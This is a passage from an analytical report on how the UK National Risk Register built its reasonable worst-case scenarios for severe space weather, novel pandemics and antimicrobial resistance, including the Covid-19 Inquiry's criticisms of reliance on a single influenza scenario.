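The older one is a 2006 paper by Kappenman, which rests on a single measurement of currents in a Swedish railway circuit during the storm of May 1921. Kappenman compared it with similar but smaller currents in 1982, when the rate of magnetic change was also known, and scaled that rate up to estimate the one in 1921. A 2011 study by Thomson and colleagues instead applied extreme value analysis to magnetic measurements from northern Europe between 1982 and 2010. This technique fits a curve to the largest values in a record and extends it to values too rare to appear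 there.

One measurement from 1921 would be weak evidence by itself, and 28 years of data is a short record for estimating a once-a-century event. But the two methods are very different and broadly agree, which is reassuring. Later statistical studies of the UK, Canada and northern Europe gave similar results.

The figure of 5,000 is deliberately cautious, however. For a once-a-century event, the statistical studies put the top of the 95% confidence interval at 4,000–5,000 nanotesla per minute, and the experts based their worst case on that upper limit. A spike of that size may well be rarer than once a century. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Extreme space weather*, the 2013 study that applied the scenario to British infrastructure, treated it as an event expected once in 100 to 200 years.

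The estimated hazard also depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. For a storm expected once in 200 years, the same statistical studies give a worst case of 8,000–9,000 nanotesla per minute, nearly double the figure for a storm expected once in 100 years. Officials use the once-in-a-century benchmark for many risks by convention, and nothing about the Sun makes it a natural cutoff.

Engineers then had to work out what the spike would do to the grid. The academy's study estimated that the spike could damage about six large transformers in England and Wales and seven in Scotland, with repairs taking weeks or months. National Grid expected about two of the network's more than 600 connection points to lose supply. Other places might have local interruptions of a few hours. A long power cut would be a severe emergency, but only in a few areas. The American estimate of 2008 might have led British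 planners to expect much worse, although the two countries' grids differ and the estimates measure different things.

When researchers modelled the storm of March 1989, they found the largest currents at the eastern and western edges of southern England and Wales, in places such as East Anglia, Cornwall and Pembrokeshire. This agrees with what National Grid reported after the storm. The aurora usually occurs further north, which suggests that Scotland would be at greatest risk, but in a very strong storm the aurora moves south, and the currents that drive the hazard move with it.

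In May 2024 the grid came through a storm in the highest class on the scale forecasters use, unharmed. Hapgood and colleagues call the storm a test of recent British research on the currents such storms induce in the grid. But they place it at the low end of that class, so it provides only limited evidence about a much larger storm.

### Treating the scenarios as one event

Separate scenarios suit discussions with individual industries, but they could give the impression that the grid, the railways and satellite navigation would fail at different times. A single geomagnetic storm can affect all three, as well as radio communications and the orbits of satellites. The experts therefore tell officials to treat the scenarios as an ensemble, a set of problems likely to occur close together. Hapgood and colleagues say this is one reason space weather ranks as a significant risk in the register.

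They distinguish two ensembles because geomagnetic storms and radiation storms have different causes and need not coincide. Some users had confused the two, for example by linking currents in the grid to radiation. The two did coincide on 12 November 1960, when separate eruptions on the Sun caused a very large geomagnetic storm and an intense radiation storm to begin at almost exactly the same time. In such cases the geomagnetic storm weakens the Earth's magnetic shield, so the radiation reaches places further from the poles.

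A severe episode could last about two weeks, the time it takes an active region to cross the side of the Sun that faces the Earth. The experts do not think anyone can reliably predict the order in which the effects would arrive, or how failures would spread from one system to another. In the 2026 edition, they also expect people to help each other at first, but warn that disinformation could undermine this.

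Combining the scenarios makes the likelihood harder to judge, because the values do not always rise together. The Carrington event, for example, was an exceptional geomagnetic storm but left no clear trace in the natural archives of radiation. If each value is the level expected once a century, a storm that reaches all of them must therefore be rarer, and an official who assigns "once a century" to the combined scenario somewhat overstates its likelihood.

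### How the numbers changed

The experts first published their scenarios in December 2012, in *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and colleagues, 2012), to support the Royal Academy of Engineering's study. Every revision has kept that title. Hapgood, Angling and colleagues (2016) produced the first revision quickly, to meet a short-term request for information. Others followed in July 2020, again coordinated by Hapgood (2020), and in January 2022. The fourth revision, published in January 2026, draws on a British research programme that ended in 2024 and on the storms of May and October that year.

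Radiation storms show most clearly how new evidence changed the scenarios. The largest one since measurements began in 1942 occurred on 23 February 1956, when an instrument in Leeds recorded neutron levels about 50 times higher than normal. For storms before 1942, scientists need indirect evidence. When very energetic particles strike the atmosphere, they create unusual forms of carbon, beryllium and chlorine, which end up in tree rings and ice. In 2012 Miyake and colleagues reported such a trace from the year 774 or 775. Later studies estimated that this storm was about 30 times the size of the 1956 storm, and identified another from 994 that was about 15 times the size of the 1956 storm.

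This discovery probably made the scenarios worse at first. In 2016, Hapgood and colleagues suggested that a once-in-a-century storm might be four times as intense as the 1956 storm, and a once-in-a-thousand-years storm 60 times as intense. But in 2017, Dyer and colleagues combined the modern measurements with the evidence from trees and ice, and found lower multiples of 2.4 and about 20.

Researchers have since identified an older storm, from about 12,350 BCE, which was 18% stronger than the one in 774 or 775. The difference is within the margin of error, so the experts took the older storm as support for their existing worst case. In the current once-in-a-thousand-years scenario for aviation, people on a single long flight near the pole would receive a dose of about 150 millisieverts. Airlines work to a limit of 20 millisieverts a year for their crews. A passenger would have about a 1% higher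 lifetime risk of fatal cancer but would not fall ill immediately.

The following table compares some of the values from 2016 with those from 2026.

| Quantity | 2016 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest magnetic change over the UK | 5,000 nanotesla per minute | 5,000 nanotesla per minute |
| Duration of the main spike | 1–2 minutes | 1–5 minutes |
| Once-a-century radiation storm, compared with February 1956 | about 4 times | 2.4 times |
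| Once-in-a-thousand-years radiation storm, compared with February 1956 | about 60 times | about 20 times |
| Radio burst, compared with December 2006 | up to the same strength | twice the strength |
| Increase in air density at the height of low satellites | up to 750% | up to 800% observed, over 1,400% in a model |
| Chance of a Carrington-size storm per decade | 6–12% | 3–12% |

The main figure for the power grid did not change in ten years, though the evidence behind it grew. Other values rose or fell, some by a factor of three. None of these changes required officials to reconsider whether space weather belonged in the register. They could list the hazard with provisional numbers and replace them later, because each number had a stated source that new research could confirm or overturn.

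Technology has changed the scenarios too. During the storms of 2003, hardly any satellites could correct their own orbits. In May 2024, many did so automatically when the upper atmosphere expanded and slowed them, which made satellites harder to track. Hapgood and colleagues now want a better understanding of how such storms affect the risk of collisions. Concern about railways has also become more specific. Recent modelling of the West Coast Main Line and of a line between Glasgow and Edinburgh indicates that a storm expected once in 100 or 200 years would cause many signal failures, including some in which a signal would show green although a train was on the track ahead.

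### How often a Carrington-size storm occurs

Published estimates of how often storms like the one in 1859 occur differ by a factor of about four. In 2016, Hapgood and colleagues cited studies that put the chance at 6–12% per decade. Ten years later, with more studies to draw on, Hapgood and colleagues gave a range of 3–12%. If the chance is constant over time, the wider range means one such storm about every 80 to 330 years, and a 26–72% chance of at least one in a century.

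More research has thus widened the range, which is unsurprising given how few extreme storms there are to count. The storm of 1921 was probably about as strong as the Carrington event, and one in September 1770 may have been as well. With two or three cases in 250 years, the estimate depends heavily on how each researcher extends the curve from smaller storms to the largest ones.

The estimated frequency also depends on how large the Carrington event was. Scientists compare storms using an index of the ring of electric current that builds up around the Earth, where a more negative number means a stronger storm. The 1989 storm reached −589 nanotesla. A 2003 study put the Carrington event at −1,760, but more recent work suggests between −850 and −1,050. A lower threshold for a "Carrington-size" storm means that more storms will meet it, so frequency estimates are comparable only if they use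 the same threshold.

Officials cannot apply these estimates directly to the power grid scenario, because the index measures the strength of the whole storm, while the danger to the grid comes from sudden local changes in the magnetic field. In March 1989 the fastest change in Britain came about four hours before the index reached its extreme. The chance of another Carrington event is therefore different from the chance of a 5,000-nanotesla spike over Britain. The experts still use the frequency of severe storms as a guide to the frequency of dangerous spikes, because severe storms produce more of these sudden changes.

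Agreement within a factor of four is fairly good for a hazard that has never struck a modern grid at full strength. That range is slightly narrower than one of the register's likelihood bands.

### The date of the entry

Sources give different dates for when severe space weather was added to the UK's National Risk Register. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), UKRI's *UK scientists help plan for the effects of solar storms on Earth* and Civil Service World's *Sunshine friend or foe* all give 2011. But the public register had no 2011 edition. The Cabinet Office recorded severe space weather as an addition to the 2012 edition, and Lawless (2012) reported it as news that March in *Solar storms join floods, terrorism as risks to UK*.

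The 2012 register was based on the classified assessment of 2011. In Parallel Parliament's *Solar Flares and Electricity Grid Reliance* (2020), a minister said that the government first recognised the risk in its 2011 assessment. So officials identified the gap in 2010, added the hazard to the classified assessment in 2011 and included it in the public register in 2012. The classified entry cannot have been final before the autumn of 2011, because Beddington still had the draft for comment in mid-September.

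### What got space weather onto the list

Hapgood and colleagues say severe space weather was added to the risk register mainly because of the review of natural hazards that followed the ash cloud. The timing supports this, since the expert group was at work within months of the eruption and the entry followed about a year later.

However, the ash cloud may have sped up work that was already under way. In 2010 the Royal Astronomical Society wrote to MPs and listed discussions about adding space weather to the register among the positive steps of the past few years. It didn't date these discussions, so they might have begun only after the eruption. Another reason for interest was that scientists expected solar activity to peak between 2012 and 2014. Miller pointed out that the peak might coincide with the London Olympics, and that a storm that stopped the broadcast of the 100 metres would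 be embarrassing.

Organised scientists were also important, because officials could hardly have had a credible scenario so soon without them. The society submitted detailed evidence, and in November 2010 its representative, Mike Hapgood, appeared before the Commons committee with a director of National Grid and Paul Cannon of the Royal Academy of Engineering, as UK Parliament's *Space weather events* (2010) records. Hapgood later coordinated the scenario reports, and Cannon was the lead author of the academy's study.

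But expertise had not been enough before 2010. The society complained that its members had experienced years of "pass the parcel", in which every public body they approached said the responsibility lay elsewhere. The earth scientists who warned about Icelandic volcanoes had a similar experience. This changed in 2010, when one part of government took responsibility for asking about missing hazards and was ready to listen to the answer.

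The agreed format helped in a different way, by specifying exactly what officials needed from the scientists, which a general warning about solar storms would not have supplied. It probably had less influence on the original decision to list the hazard, because the experts published their first report about nine months after the new register appeared. Their unpublished work may have reached officials earlier. TechRadar's *Solar flares alongside terrorist attacks in UK civil emergencies list* describes Mark Gibbs of the Met Office, a co-author of that first report, as a member of the panel behind the entry. The format was more clearly useful afterwards, when the experts could correct individual numbers without reopening the whole case.

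The government included severe space weather in the public register before it understood the consequences. In September 2011, with the draft assessment nearly complete, the Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude told MPs that more work was needed to understand what a serious storm would do. His department and the energy department were still studying this with National Grid and the British Geological Survey. The academy's estimate of how many transformers might fail came out in 2013, a year after the public entry.

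## Choosing a scenario for a disease nobody has seen: novel pandemics

For space weather, scientists knew the cause and had to work out how severe its effects could be. A new pandemic arrives every few decades, but nobody knows which pathogen will cause the next one, and the right drugs, vaccines and precautions depend largely on the pathogen. Until 2023, UK officials planned in detail for influenza and put other new diseases into a second, much smaller entry, but Covid-19 did not fit either one.

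### Why influenza headed the register

The UK government warned in the first NRR that up to half the population could catch pandemic influenza and that 750,000 people could die, as the trade magazine StrategicRISK reported. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) still ranked pandemic disease as the highest risk on its matrix. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) rated an "influenza-type pandemic" the most severe non-malicious risk.

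The case for influenza rested on three pandemics in the twentieth century. The 1918–19 pandemic killed an estimated 228,000 people in the UK and 20–40 million worldwide. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics were much milder, with 1–4 million deaths worldwide between them. Experts agreed that another influenza pandemic was very likely, though they could not say when. Few other hazards in the catastrophic range had such a good historical record.

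The reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths, however, went well beyond that record. It is more than three times the British toll of 1918–19, although the population has grown since. The figure came from the government's advisory group on pandemic modelling, according to planning guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence. It follows if half of a population of 60 million fall ill and 2.5% of those who fall ill die.

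The guidance warned that combining these figures could be misleading, because a pandemic was unlikely to have both a very high illness rate and a very high death rate. It still recommended the combined figure for national planning. Local planners, who would have to store the bodies, received a lower figure of up to 300,000 additional deaths across the UK over 15 weeks.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic caused about 1,550 excess deaths in the UK, far below the entry's worst case, but officials left the risk where it was. They reasoned that the three earlier pandemics had all differed in severity, so a mild one was no guide to the next. This reasoning was sound, but it also applies to the type of disease, where officials were much more willing to assume that the next pandemic would resemble the last few.

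### The smaller entry for new diseases

Officials also considered other diseases. Every edition of the register from 2010 to 2020 noted that scientists had identified more than 30 new or newly recognised infections in the previous 25 or 30 years, most of them from animals. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012) called it "highly probable" that another would emerge abroad, and pointed out that travellers could carry it to Britain before anyone detected it.

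Britain based its scenario for such a disease on SARS, which emerged in Asia in November 2002. By the time health authorities contained it in July 2003, it had infected over 8,000 people worldwide and killed more than 750. Most had caught it from a severely ill relative or from patients in hospital. The model for Britain was the Toronto outbreak, which had 251 cases in two waves. For each patient, health authorities had to investigate and isolate an average of ten close contacts and follow up another hundred people less intensively, which makes about 27,600 contacts in all. *The National Risk Register's Value to Business and Communities*, a commentary from RUSI, describes SARS as the reasonable worst case for non-pandemic infectious disease "pending a review".

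The following table shows the figures for the two entries in each edition.

| Edition | Influenza pandemic: people ill or infected | Influenza pandemic: UK deaths | New disease: people ill or infected | New disease: UK deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | up to half the population | 50,000–750,000 | 251, as in Toronto | no figure |
| 2012 and 2013 | up to half | potentially hundreds of thousands | 251, as in Toronto | no figure |
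| 2015 | half | 20,000–750,000 | about 2,000 | about 100 |
| 2017 | up to half | 20,000–750,000 | several thousand | up to 100 |
| 2020 | up to half | up to hundreds of thousands | thousands | hundreds |

Officials also judged a new disease less likely than an influenza pandemic. In 2012 and 2013, they put the chance of an influenza pandemic over five years between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, and the chance of an outbreak of another infectious disease between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) and the UK government's December 2020 edition also rated a new disease as the less likely of the two.

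A reader comparing the entries would have concluded that a new disease was less likely than influenza and that its worst case would be thousands of times smaller. The lower likelihood was defensible on the historical record, but the smaller worst case depended on an assumption about containment.

### The gap between the two scenarios

*Emerging Infectious Disease* (Department of Health, 2024), the detailed assessment behind the 2019 new-disease entry, describes a reasonable worst case in which an airborne disease breaks out with severe consequences. It notes that airborne diseases tend to spread faster between people and make contact tracing harder. Those are the properties of a pandemic, yet the public version of the scenario had only hundreds of deaths.

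The reason appears in another internal assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The assessment, which cites research from 2017, predicted that doctors would notice a cluster of similar illnesses and hospitals would tighten infection control, which would stop the spread. It cited MERS as evidence, because MERS had rarely spread beyond close contacts and health workers. It acknowledged that sustained transmission between people was possible with a new airborne disease, and said this was why infection control was so important.

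So in the worst case for a new disease, officials assumed that the precautions would work, while for influenza they assumed that the virus would spread through the population whatever anyone did. Neither entry described a new virus other than influenza that escaped the first attempts at containment and spread everywhere.

Covid-19 was such a virus. It belonged to the same family as SARS and MERS, but people could pass it on before they had symptoms or without ever having any, which made it much harder to contain. By 15 December 2020 the UK had recorded 1,888,116 cases and 76,287 deaths. The death toll was more than 700 times the maximum in the 2017 new-disease scenario, but well within the range for influenza.

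Officials had, then, imagined a pandemic on roughly this scale, but they had done so in the entry for influenza. It was the entry for new diseases that described roughly the right kind of virus. Robert Hall, the author of a book on resilience, wrote in Rowe (2023), in *UK risk register digest*, that Covid-19 caused many more deaths than anticipated. This is true of the entry for new diseases but not of the one for influenza, whose worst case was far deadlier.

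The mismatch mattered because the UK prepared separately for each entry. For influenza, it kept enough influenza-specific antiviral drugs for half the population and had agreements to buy a vaccine within four to six months of the start of a pandemic. For a new disease, it had specialist hospital units and experienced contact tracers, but these were meant for an outbreak of perhaps a few thousand cases. Laboratories could process 2,000 Covid-19 tests a day in March 2020 and 500,000 by November. Planners working from either scenario had no reason to build that larger capacity in advance.

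The 2013 edition of the register, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released as evidence, mentions the first few infections with a new coronavirus abroad and calls for vigilance, but its scenario remained the size of Toronto's outbreak. German officials, by contrast, had worked through a scenario for a nationwide coronavirus pandemic in 2012.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Three of its criticisms concern how officials chose and used their scenario.

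The Inquiry's first finding was that the risk assessment relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. The Cabinet Office had already warned before Covid-19, in the 2019 assessment, that choosing one worst case from a group of similar risks "can mask cumulative risk". It gave the example of foot and mouth disease, which might be unlikely, although an outbreak of at least one of the many other exotic animal diseases was much more likely. The same is true of human disease. If four families of virus each have a 3% chance of causing a pandemic within five years, each belongs in the 1–5% band, but the chance of at least one pandemic is about 11%, which is a band higher.

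The assessors of human disease did not draw that conclusion, at least in the published parts of the 2019 document. They kept influenza and emerging diseases separate, with one scenario for each.

The second criticism was that officials planned to deal with the effects of a pandemic and gave too little thought to preventing them. This followed naturally from how they built the influenza scenario. Assuming that nothing slows a pandemic down is a reasonable way to estimate how bad it could be. But planners then treated the resulting number of deaths as a description of what they would face, and asked how many hospital beds and mortuary places they would need. They spent much less time on measures that would reduce the number, such as mass testing, quarantine at the border or restrictions on social contact, and on the burden those measures would place on people.

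The register's usual procedure makes this mistake more likely. Officials score a scenario's impact and then list the capabilities a response would need. That works for a solar storm, which nobody can prevent, but the response to a pandemic changes how large the emergency becomes.

Third, the Inquiry found that groupthink had weakened the advice ministers received. Advisers did not have enough freedom to disagree, and outsiders did too little to challenge them. The written record gives this finding some support, although any consensus that turns out to be wrong can look like groupthink afterwards. It shows that the modellers doubted their own worst case was realistic, and that assessors of new diseases admitted sustained transmission was possible. Neither reservation led officials to write a different scenario.

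Before the pandemic, a commentator writing for the think tank RUSI called pandemic flu "a very specific risk" to list and suggested widening the entry to serious infectious disease in general. The commentator thought it made little sense to put influenza alone at the top and group every other disease lower down, and preferred a graduated scale. The government did something close to this in 2023.

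### The defence of the influenza plans

The UK government defends its influenza plans by saying they were never only for influenza. In the 2023 register, it argued that any new pathogen that spreads through the air would, like influenza, pass quickly between people who are close together, travel around the world with passengers, and have few easy countermeasures at first. A plan for influenza would therefore overlap considerably with a plan for other respiratory diseases.

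The UK government had already made this argument before the event, writing in the 2015 edition that its plans for SARS and pandemic influenza would be the basis for responding to any new disease. The 2011 influenza strategy was also meant to be flexible. The Cabinet Office listed lessons from swine flu, including the need to respond in proportion to the virus's severity, "rather than just focusing on the 'worst case' planning assumptions". Officials wanted to assess a new virus quickly, allow for differences between age groups, and study how people were likely to behave.

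The defence is partly right, because protective equipment, plans for expanding hospital care and arrangements for large numbers of deaths are useful against any severe respiratory disease. In December 2020 the government said its influenza preparations had provided the basis for rapid action at the start of the outbreak.

But the overlap is mostly in preparations for coping with a disease that is already everywhere, and much less in those that would slow a new virus, especially in the months before a vaccine. Officials had expected to have antivirals from the first day of an influenza pandemic, and they had nothing comparable for a coronavirus. The Inquiry found that the 2011 strategy lacked adaptability and that the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Officials would have had more reason to keep the plan if it had been as flexible as they intended.

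Hall makes a different objection, that someone has to decide what is "reasonable" and that this judgement is subjective. He says officials chose the influenza scenario because it was what the National Health Service could reasonably plan for, but he cites no evidence, and the modellers' advice suggests that they started from illness and death rates. His general point is harder to dismiss, because a department that both chooses the scenario and pays for the preparations has an interest in how demanding the scenario is.

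The Inquiry recommended that the UK government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, along with ways to prevent or limit each emergency. The government responded in January 2025 and reported on its progress in July. It set up the expert advisory groups and agreed that more independent scrutiny would reduce the danger of groupthink. The Department of Health and Social Care was finishing a plan for respiratory diseases, which it would then adapt to diseases that spread in other ways.

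The commitment on scenarios was weaker. The review of the method would examine how assessors could refer to variations and additional scenarios "more prominently". Assessors would still score a single scenario, but the alternatives would be easier to find. Officials are also piloting a more radical approach with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which starts from the country's capabilities and assesses how well they would deal with a broad range of scenarios.

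### From influenza to Disease X

In August 2023 the government replaced the influenza scenario with a general one for any pandemic. In its reasonable worst case, half the population falls ill, 4% of those with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. That means about 1.34 million people in hospital and up to 840,000 deaths. The emergency lasts at least nine months, in one or more waves.

The influenza guidance also had half the population falling ill and up to 4% of patients needing hospital care, and its 750,000 deaths imply the same fatality rate of 2.5%. The new death total is higher mainly because the population is larger. Officials had changed the name of the disease and widened the planning around it, but they kept the rates from the influenza scenario. In one place the 2023 text still describes the worst case as "based on an influenza-like illness".

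The wording of the public scenario is also somewhat inconsistent. It describes a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", although respiratory spread is itself a transmission route. A classified version of the entry, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), uses the same phrase without "respiratory". Elsewhere in the entry, the government explained that experts consider a respiratory pathogen the most likely cause, judging by pandemics since 1900, and that it also plans for four other routes: blood and sexual contact, touch, food and water, and carriers such as mosquitoes.

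The entry also names a coronavirus, a sexually transmitted infection and an enterovirus as variations. Enterovirus infections are usually mild but can cause serious illness if the virus reaches the brain or spinal cord. The entry gives no separate figures for cases or deaths for any of the three variations.

By 2026 the entry had come to focus mainly on an unknown pathogen. In its guide to that year's register, the UK government presents the pandemic risk under the heading "disease X", a World Health Organization term. The government rates the impact as catastrophic and the likelihood as 5–25% over five years. Officials still assume that up to half the population will have symptoms, but now add that the share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen. They expect pressure on health and social care to last for several years.

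The smaller entry has remained through all these changes. In 2023 its worst case was a virus that spreads from animals to people abroad and causes up to 2,000 cases in the UK, up to a quarter of them fatal. That would mean up to 500 deaths and up to 200,000 contacts to trace or monitor. In the 2026 matrix, the entry is in the same likelihood band as a pandemic, with an impact score one level lower.

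### How to describe a hazard without knowing its cause

Disease X shows that a register can list a hazard without anyone knowing what will cause it. Officials describe the hazard by the properties any cause would need to have.

For a pandemic, officials first specify how the disease spreads and what share of the population it infects. They then set the shares of patients who need hospital care and who die. Multiplying the number of people infected by each of these shares gives the number of hospital patients and deaths. Officials can then estimate wider consequences, such as staff absence, closed schools and interrupted supplies. Finally, they list the capabilities that would help. In 2023 these included early detection, tests that laboratories can produce in large numbers, contact tracing that can expand quickly, protective equipment, and research capacity for developing vaccines and treatments.

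When there are many candidate pathogens, the method lets officials estimate how likely it is that some pathogen will reach the specified scale, without guessing which one. It also directs money towards capabilities that work against many diseases. A laboratory that can develop a new test within weeks is useful against any new virus, whereas a stock of influenza drugs helps only against influenza.

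But a scenario that leaves the cause open still rests on assumptions, as the reused influenza figures show. Two diseases could each infect half the population and kill 2.5% of patients, causing the same number of deaths, and still require very different responses. If one kills mainly the elderly and the other mainly children, the decisions about care homes and schools will differ. If mosquitoes carry the disease, keeping people apart will achieve little. If people are infectious before they feel ill, isolating patients with symptoms will not be enough.

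The description therefore has to include the properties of the disease that determine the response, even when they hardly affect the score. For Covid-19, one such property was spread without symptoms. In the 2023 scenario for an emerging disease, officials still assumed that patients would have visible symptoms by the time they could infect others.

### One detailed scenario or several varied ones

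A single detailed scenario has advantages that are easy to forget after it has failed. It gives planners definite quantities. When officials assumed that up to half the population would fall ill with influenza, they knew to keep enough antivirals for half. Hospitals, schools and local forums can work from the same numbers, so their plans fit together. Small organisations don't have enough staff to plan for six different pandemics. Each entry can also have only one position on the matrix, so someone must decide which version to score.

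One severe scenario can also cover milder versions of the same emergency, but only when they need less of the same thing. A hospital system that can handle a million patients can handle half a million. The new-disease outbreak, though smaller than the influenza pandemic, needed different things, above all rapid tracing and isolation, which planning for the influenza pandemic did not provide.

A varied set of scenarios exposes such gaps better. Officials can take a plan written for influenza and ask how well it would work if there were no antivirals, or if people spread the disease before they had symptoms. They can then see which parts of the plan depend on a particular assumption, without having to predict which variation will occur.

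Adding scenarios makes more work for the same experts, and a long list may let every department prepare for whichever scenario it finds easiest. A longer list also does not guarantee variety. Planners would have learned very little about a coronavirus from ten influenza scenarios of different severity. If the same group writes all the scenarios, they may all share its blind spots, so the Inquiry's criticism of groupthink applies directly to the choice of scenarios.

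Officials could combine the two approaches by scoring and publishing one severe scenario, then adding a few variations that each change an assumption on which the response depends. The 2023 pandemic entry has this form, but its variations have too little detail to test a plan against. A coronavirus variation would be much more useful if it specified how many people spread the disease without symptoms, how long tests and vaccines would take to arrive, and how many deaths early action could prevent.

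The most useful addition might be a scenario between the two existing ones. The 2023 emerging-disease entry is for an outbreak of up to 2,000 cases, and the pandemic entry is for about 33 million. Officials acknowledge that such an outbreak could become a pandemic if containment fails. But they have published no scenario for the weeks in between, when the virus has escaped the first controls and a fast response could still make the largest difference.

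## Placing a slow-moving hazard: antimicrobial resistance

Unlike a pandemic, antimicrobial resistance has no definite beginning. People in the UK were already dying of resistant infections when England's chief medical officer asked for it to be added to the register in 2013. Officials first described it in the register in 2015, placed it on the matrix in 2020 and removed it in 2023.

### Why resistance has no starting date

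The best-known antimicrobial drugs are antibiotics, which treat bacterial infections. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the vulnerable bacteria die, and any resistant ones survive and multiply. This happens naturally, but doctors, vets and farmers speed it up by using the drugs unnecessarily. Poor hygiene also helps resistant strains spread.

Antimicrobial drugs fail gradually, against one infection after another. In November 2012 David Livermore, a specialist at the Health Protection Agency, the public body then responsible for controlling infectious disease, listed facts about resistance that Medical News Today summarised. Penicillin no longer worked against staphylococcal wound infections, and doctors were increasingly using their reserve drugs against *E. coli*. As bacteria become resistant to these too, doctors turn to drugs that are more toxic and less effective. Livermore expected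 that doctors would always find something to prescribe, so even in the worst case treatment would decline over a long period.

Resistance has advanced further in gonorrhoea than in most infections. By early 2013 only one effective treatment was left, and a year later doctors were seeing some resistance to that as well. In 2018 a patient in the UK had the first known case worldwide that none of the recommended drugs could cure. None of these developments started an emergency, though each can be dated.

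### The campaign for an entry

In a House of Lords debate in July 2013, a speaker traced warnings about antimicrobial resistance back to a 1998 report by the Lords' science committee (Parallel Parliament, 2013). The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, also raised the issue in 1998. Yet none of the four editions of the register published between 2008 and 2013 had an entry for it.

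Dame Sally Davies, the chief medical officer and the government's most senior medical adviser in England, told MPs that she would ask the Cabinet Office to add antibiotic resistance to the national risk register, Dawn reported. She was giving evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 23 January 2013 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Chief Medical Officer, Department of Health*, 2013). Andrew Miller, who had led the inquiry into the ash cloud, still chaired the committee. Davies described an "apocalyptic scenario" in which she would need a new hip in 20 years and die of an ordinary infection because no antibiotic worked.

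Davies repeated the request in her annual report on 11 March, as one of 17 recommendations. According to Medical Xpress' *Antibiotics resistance a 'catastrophic' global threat, UK warns* (2013), she wanted the government to rank resistance alongside terrorism. RUSI endorsed the request the same day in Cole's *BACKGROUND*. Davies had been the main speaker at a RUSI workshop in February, and RUSI published lecture notes on resistance and healthcare security by Neil Woodford of the Health Protection Agency. The agency's known part in the campaign was supplying this kind of evidence. The Science Media Centre collected scientists' reactions to the request. One scientist welcomed the proposed entry and pointed out that the World Economic Forum had included antibiotic resistance in its survey of global risks that January.

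The UK government replied on 10 September 2013, when it published a five-year strategy on resistance. In *UK Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy published*, it said it had accepted all of Davies's recommendations on resistance and that work to add the problem to the NSRA was under way.

Davies had asked for something slightly different, an entry in the public register of civil emergencies, which was based on the five-year NRA. The NSRA, which was then separate from the NRA, looked up to 20 years ahead and was meant to inform security, foreign and defence policy, according to the Cabinet Office's *2016 National Risk Assessment* (2016). Putting antimicrobial resistance in the NSRA was reasonable, because Davies's warning was about what might happen in 20 years.

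The legal definition of an emergency allowed antimicrobial resistance to be included in the public register. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency can be an "event or situation" that threatens serious damage to human welfare, and a situation can develop slowly. The register's own rules were narrower. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies 2017 edition* (2017) states that it considered only events that could plausibly happen within five years.

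In March 2014, Davies told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2014) that the health and environment departments had already put resistance on their own risk registers. Experts had held workshops on how to model it, and officials were preparing the case for a national entry under Cabinet Office guidelines. Davies expected the listing before Christmas, though the Cabinet Office had not yet confirmed what form its next update would take.

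### What the case rested on

Surveillance data were mixed. Infections with MRSA, the best-known resistant hospital bacterium, had fallen by 80% since 2003 as hospitals improved their hygiene, but resistance was rising in *E. coli*, which caused a third of all bloodstream infections. A minister who followed only the news about MRSA could have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Davies also asked for better surveillance, in the NHS and worldwide, which suggests that the counts were still incomplete.

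Some of the figures in the press covered more than antimicrobial resistance. Davies's estimate that infections cost England £30 billion a year, for example, included all infections and the working days lost to them. HM Government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020) gives the annual cost of resistance to the NHS as about £95 million, roughly 300 times less, though this excludes costs to the wider economy.

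The evidence on new drugs was stronger. The UK Government's *Antimicrobial resistance poses ‘catastrophic threat’, says Chief Medical Officer* describes a two-decade "discovery void" in which companies developed very few new antibiotics. Davies told MPs that a new drug takes at least 10 years to reach patients, and usually 20. Developing one was usually estimated to cost £1 billion, including failed attempts, and companies could earn more from drugs for chronic diseases.

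These long delays made part of the future predictable. If few drugs were in development in 2013, few would reach patients in the following decade, whatever governments did next. Space physicists know much more about the Sun than they did in 1859, but they can't make a comparable prediction about when the next extreme storm will come.

The campaign gave less information about how many people might die. The story of the hip operation described what could happen to one patient but didn't indicate how many others it would happen to. In March 2014, Davies was still discussing with the World Health Organization and the World Bank how to produce better economic studies of the problem.

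### The 80,000 deaths in the 2015 register

Resistance first appeared in the public register in March 2015. The Cabinet Office described one large, hypothetical outbreak of a blood infection caused by resistant bacteria, in which about 200,000 people would be infected and 80,000 of them might die. Both the BBC's *Antibiotic resistance* and UK Parliament's *antimicrobial resistance* give these figures correctly. Some readers mistook them for a yearly forecast, however, and Scientist Live's *80,000 deaths could be avoided with new antibiotics* says that 80,000 people could die "each year".

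The 2015 scenario had about three times as many infections as a real year but 40 times as many deaths. England had just over 60,000 severe resistant infections in 2018, and the government estimated in 2020 that resistance caused about 2,000 deaths a year across the UK. The comparison is rough, because the 2,000 covers only deaths due to resistance itself, while some of the 80,000 people who died in the scenario would have died even with working drugs. But most of the difference in deaths comes from the assumption that two in five patients would die because no existing drug worked well.

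Outsiders could not check that assumption. When the Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament how it had calculated the risk, the minister replied in *Emergencies* (Letwin, 2016) that the method was not for public disclosure beyond what the register already contained. He added that the Department of Health owned the risk and was preparing a paper for *The Lancet* on the analysis behind the national strategy. The space weather experts, by contrast, had published a source for each of their values.

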